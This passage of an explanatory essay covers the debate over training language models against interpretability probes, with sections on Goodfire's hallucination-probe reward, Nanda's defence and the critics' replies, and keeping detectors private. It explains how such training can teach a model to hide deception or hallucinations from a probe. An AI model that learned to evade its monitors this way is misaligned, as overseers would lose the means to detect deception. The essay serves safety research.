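Simply removing the pirate direction from the gradient doesn't work, because the model learns to express the same style another way. Goodfire says other algorithms avoid this problem, and calls the general principle "not fighting backprop" (backprop is the calculation that produces the gradients). If the training data favor pirate speech, the developer must give the model an easier alternative instead of just blocking one way of learning it.

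Goodfire's main evidence comes from reducing hallucinations (facts that a model makes up). The reward for reinforcement learning comes from a probe that detects hallucinations in the activations of a frozen copy of the model. Training therefore can't defeat the probe just by changing the model's own activations, although the model could still learn to write text whose hallucinations the probe misses. Goodfire reports that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. This is encouraging, but it is the company's own result, and a model has less to gain from hiding a mistake than from hiding deliberate deception.

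### Nanda's defence and the replies

Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, defends this research but doesn't claim that companies should use the results in their most advanced models. Some goals may be easier to specify using a model's internals, such as that the model behave well for the right reason and not because it knows it is being watched. He also doubts that interpretability is already a reliable final test. In February 2026, he didn't trust any existing lie detector and considered Anthropic's use of interpretability in its published model assessments experimental.

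Nanda distinguishes several ways to use interpretability tools in training. A developer can calculate gradients through a probe, which gives the model exact information about how to defeat it. She can use the probe's score only as a reward, which gives the model much less information about the probe. Or she can change activations during training, for instance by removing an unwanted concept. He worries more about methods that periodically retrain the probe, since the model may eventually learn to represent the concept in a way that no probe can detect. If the probe stays fixed, the developer can probably train a new one afterwards to check the model.

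Nanda also guesses that training for pure capabilities would do much less damage to later safety checks than training for safety. Training against a deception probe rewards a model for hiding deception, even though the developer's aim is safer, while using internal signals to make the model write tidier code does not. On this view, Deng and colleagues' penalty on features for unwanted languages would be harmless, and Nanda mentions adapting to a user's language as a use that doesn't worry him.

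In the replies, one critic predicted that companies would assume a useful technique was harmless until somebody proved otherwise. Nanda answered that other researchers could easily test this even if the company selling the technique did not. They would also have to show that the training had broken a tool worth keeping, which is harder while so few tools have proved useful. Another commenter questioned his claim that changing a leading laboratory's training software would be too much trouble unless the gains were large. The commenter thought that adding a probe's score to the reward would take a few days at most, and Nanda conceded that this method would be only "fairly annoying".

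Byrnes thinks a different design might avoid the problem. In his account of the human brain, beliefs and desires are separate systems that learn in different ways. A detector could read the beliefs and affect only the reward that trains the desires, so training would never directly push the beliefs into a form the detector can't read. A few days after publishing, he added a correction saying that if such a system happened to find a deceptive plan that didn't set off the detector, the reward could still teach it to repeat that plan. Language models also lack this separation, so the proposal is of little immediate use to their developers.

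Others have looked for conditions under which companies could use the technique. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* proposes that a company evaluate the model as it was before such training and make that version as widely available as the new one. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (July 2026) argues against a blanket ban and says the real danger is training on every reliable method until none is left for checking. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) goes further, calling training on interpretability the most promising path to alignment, but warns that developers could easily do it badly.

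### Who would buy the technique

*themanxloiner's shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, asked whether Goodfire's new funding was a big deal. One critic replied that it would probably make interpretability harder, because the company planned to train models against the available measurements. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, answered that in a risky setting, such as a leading company's next large model, he would endorse this training only with a strong solution to the test-set problem. He also promised that Goodfire would not work on self-improving superintelligence.

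The critic asked whether the leading AI companies would be customers. McGrath thought it highly unlikely, since there are few of them, each would want exclusive rights, and any of them could save money by developing the technique itself. But he did not rule it out. Goodfire might sell them tools for monitoring finished models, or techniques that help alignment but also slightly improve capabilities. A safe training method would also be useless if nobody used it on the models that matter. The critic still did not understand how investors expected to make money without those customers, and suggested that one of the companies might buy Goodfire.

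This business gives Goodfire a reason to keep its best methods private, but McGrath's answer to the test-set problem depends on publishing. Goodfire suggests using one group of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. Training tools have to run constantly, so they need to use little compute, as SAEs and transcoders do. A final test can use slower tools, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length. The company expects to release a substantial part of its work, since the separation works better when many different tools exist. It also acknowledges that tools based on the same assumptions about how models store concepts may fail together.

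### Keeping some detectors private

The dispute suggests a narrower kind of secrecy for toolmakers than the 2023 debate did. An auditor could publish the library she uses to train probes and a paper on how well they work, but withhold some of the probes and the examples she trained them on. A company could then use her methods but couldn't train its model against the probes she withheld.

This would give only partial protection. A company can use the published method to train its own deception probe and train its model against that probe. If the model learns to represent deception differently, the auditor's private probe may fail too. How often this happens is an empirical question, and Nanda lists several versions of this question among the reasons to do the research.

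Keeping a detector private also prevents outside checks like Chanin's audit of SCR and TPP, and an auditor working alone might never notice a similar fault. She could let a few independent researchers test her detectors under an agreement not to share them. She could also publish each set once she has replaced it, so that others can look for mistakes in it.
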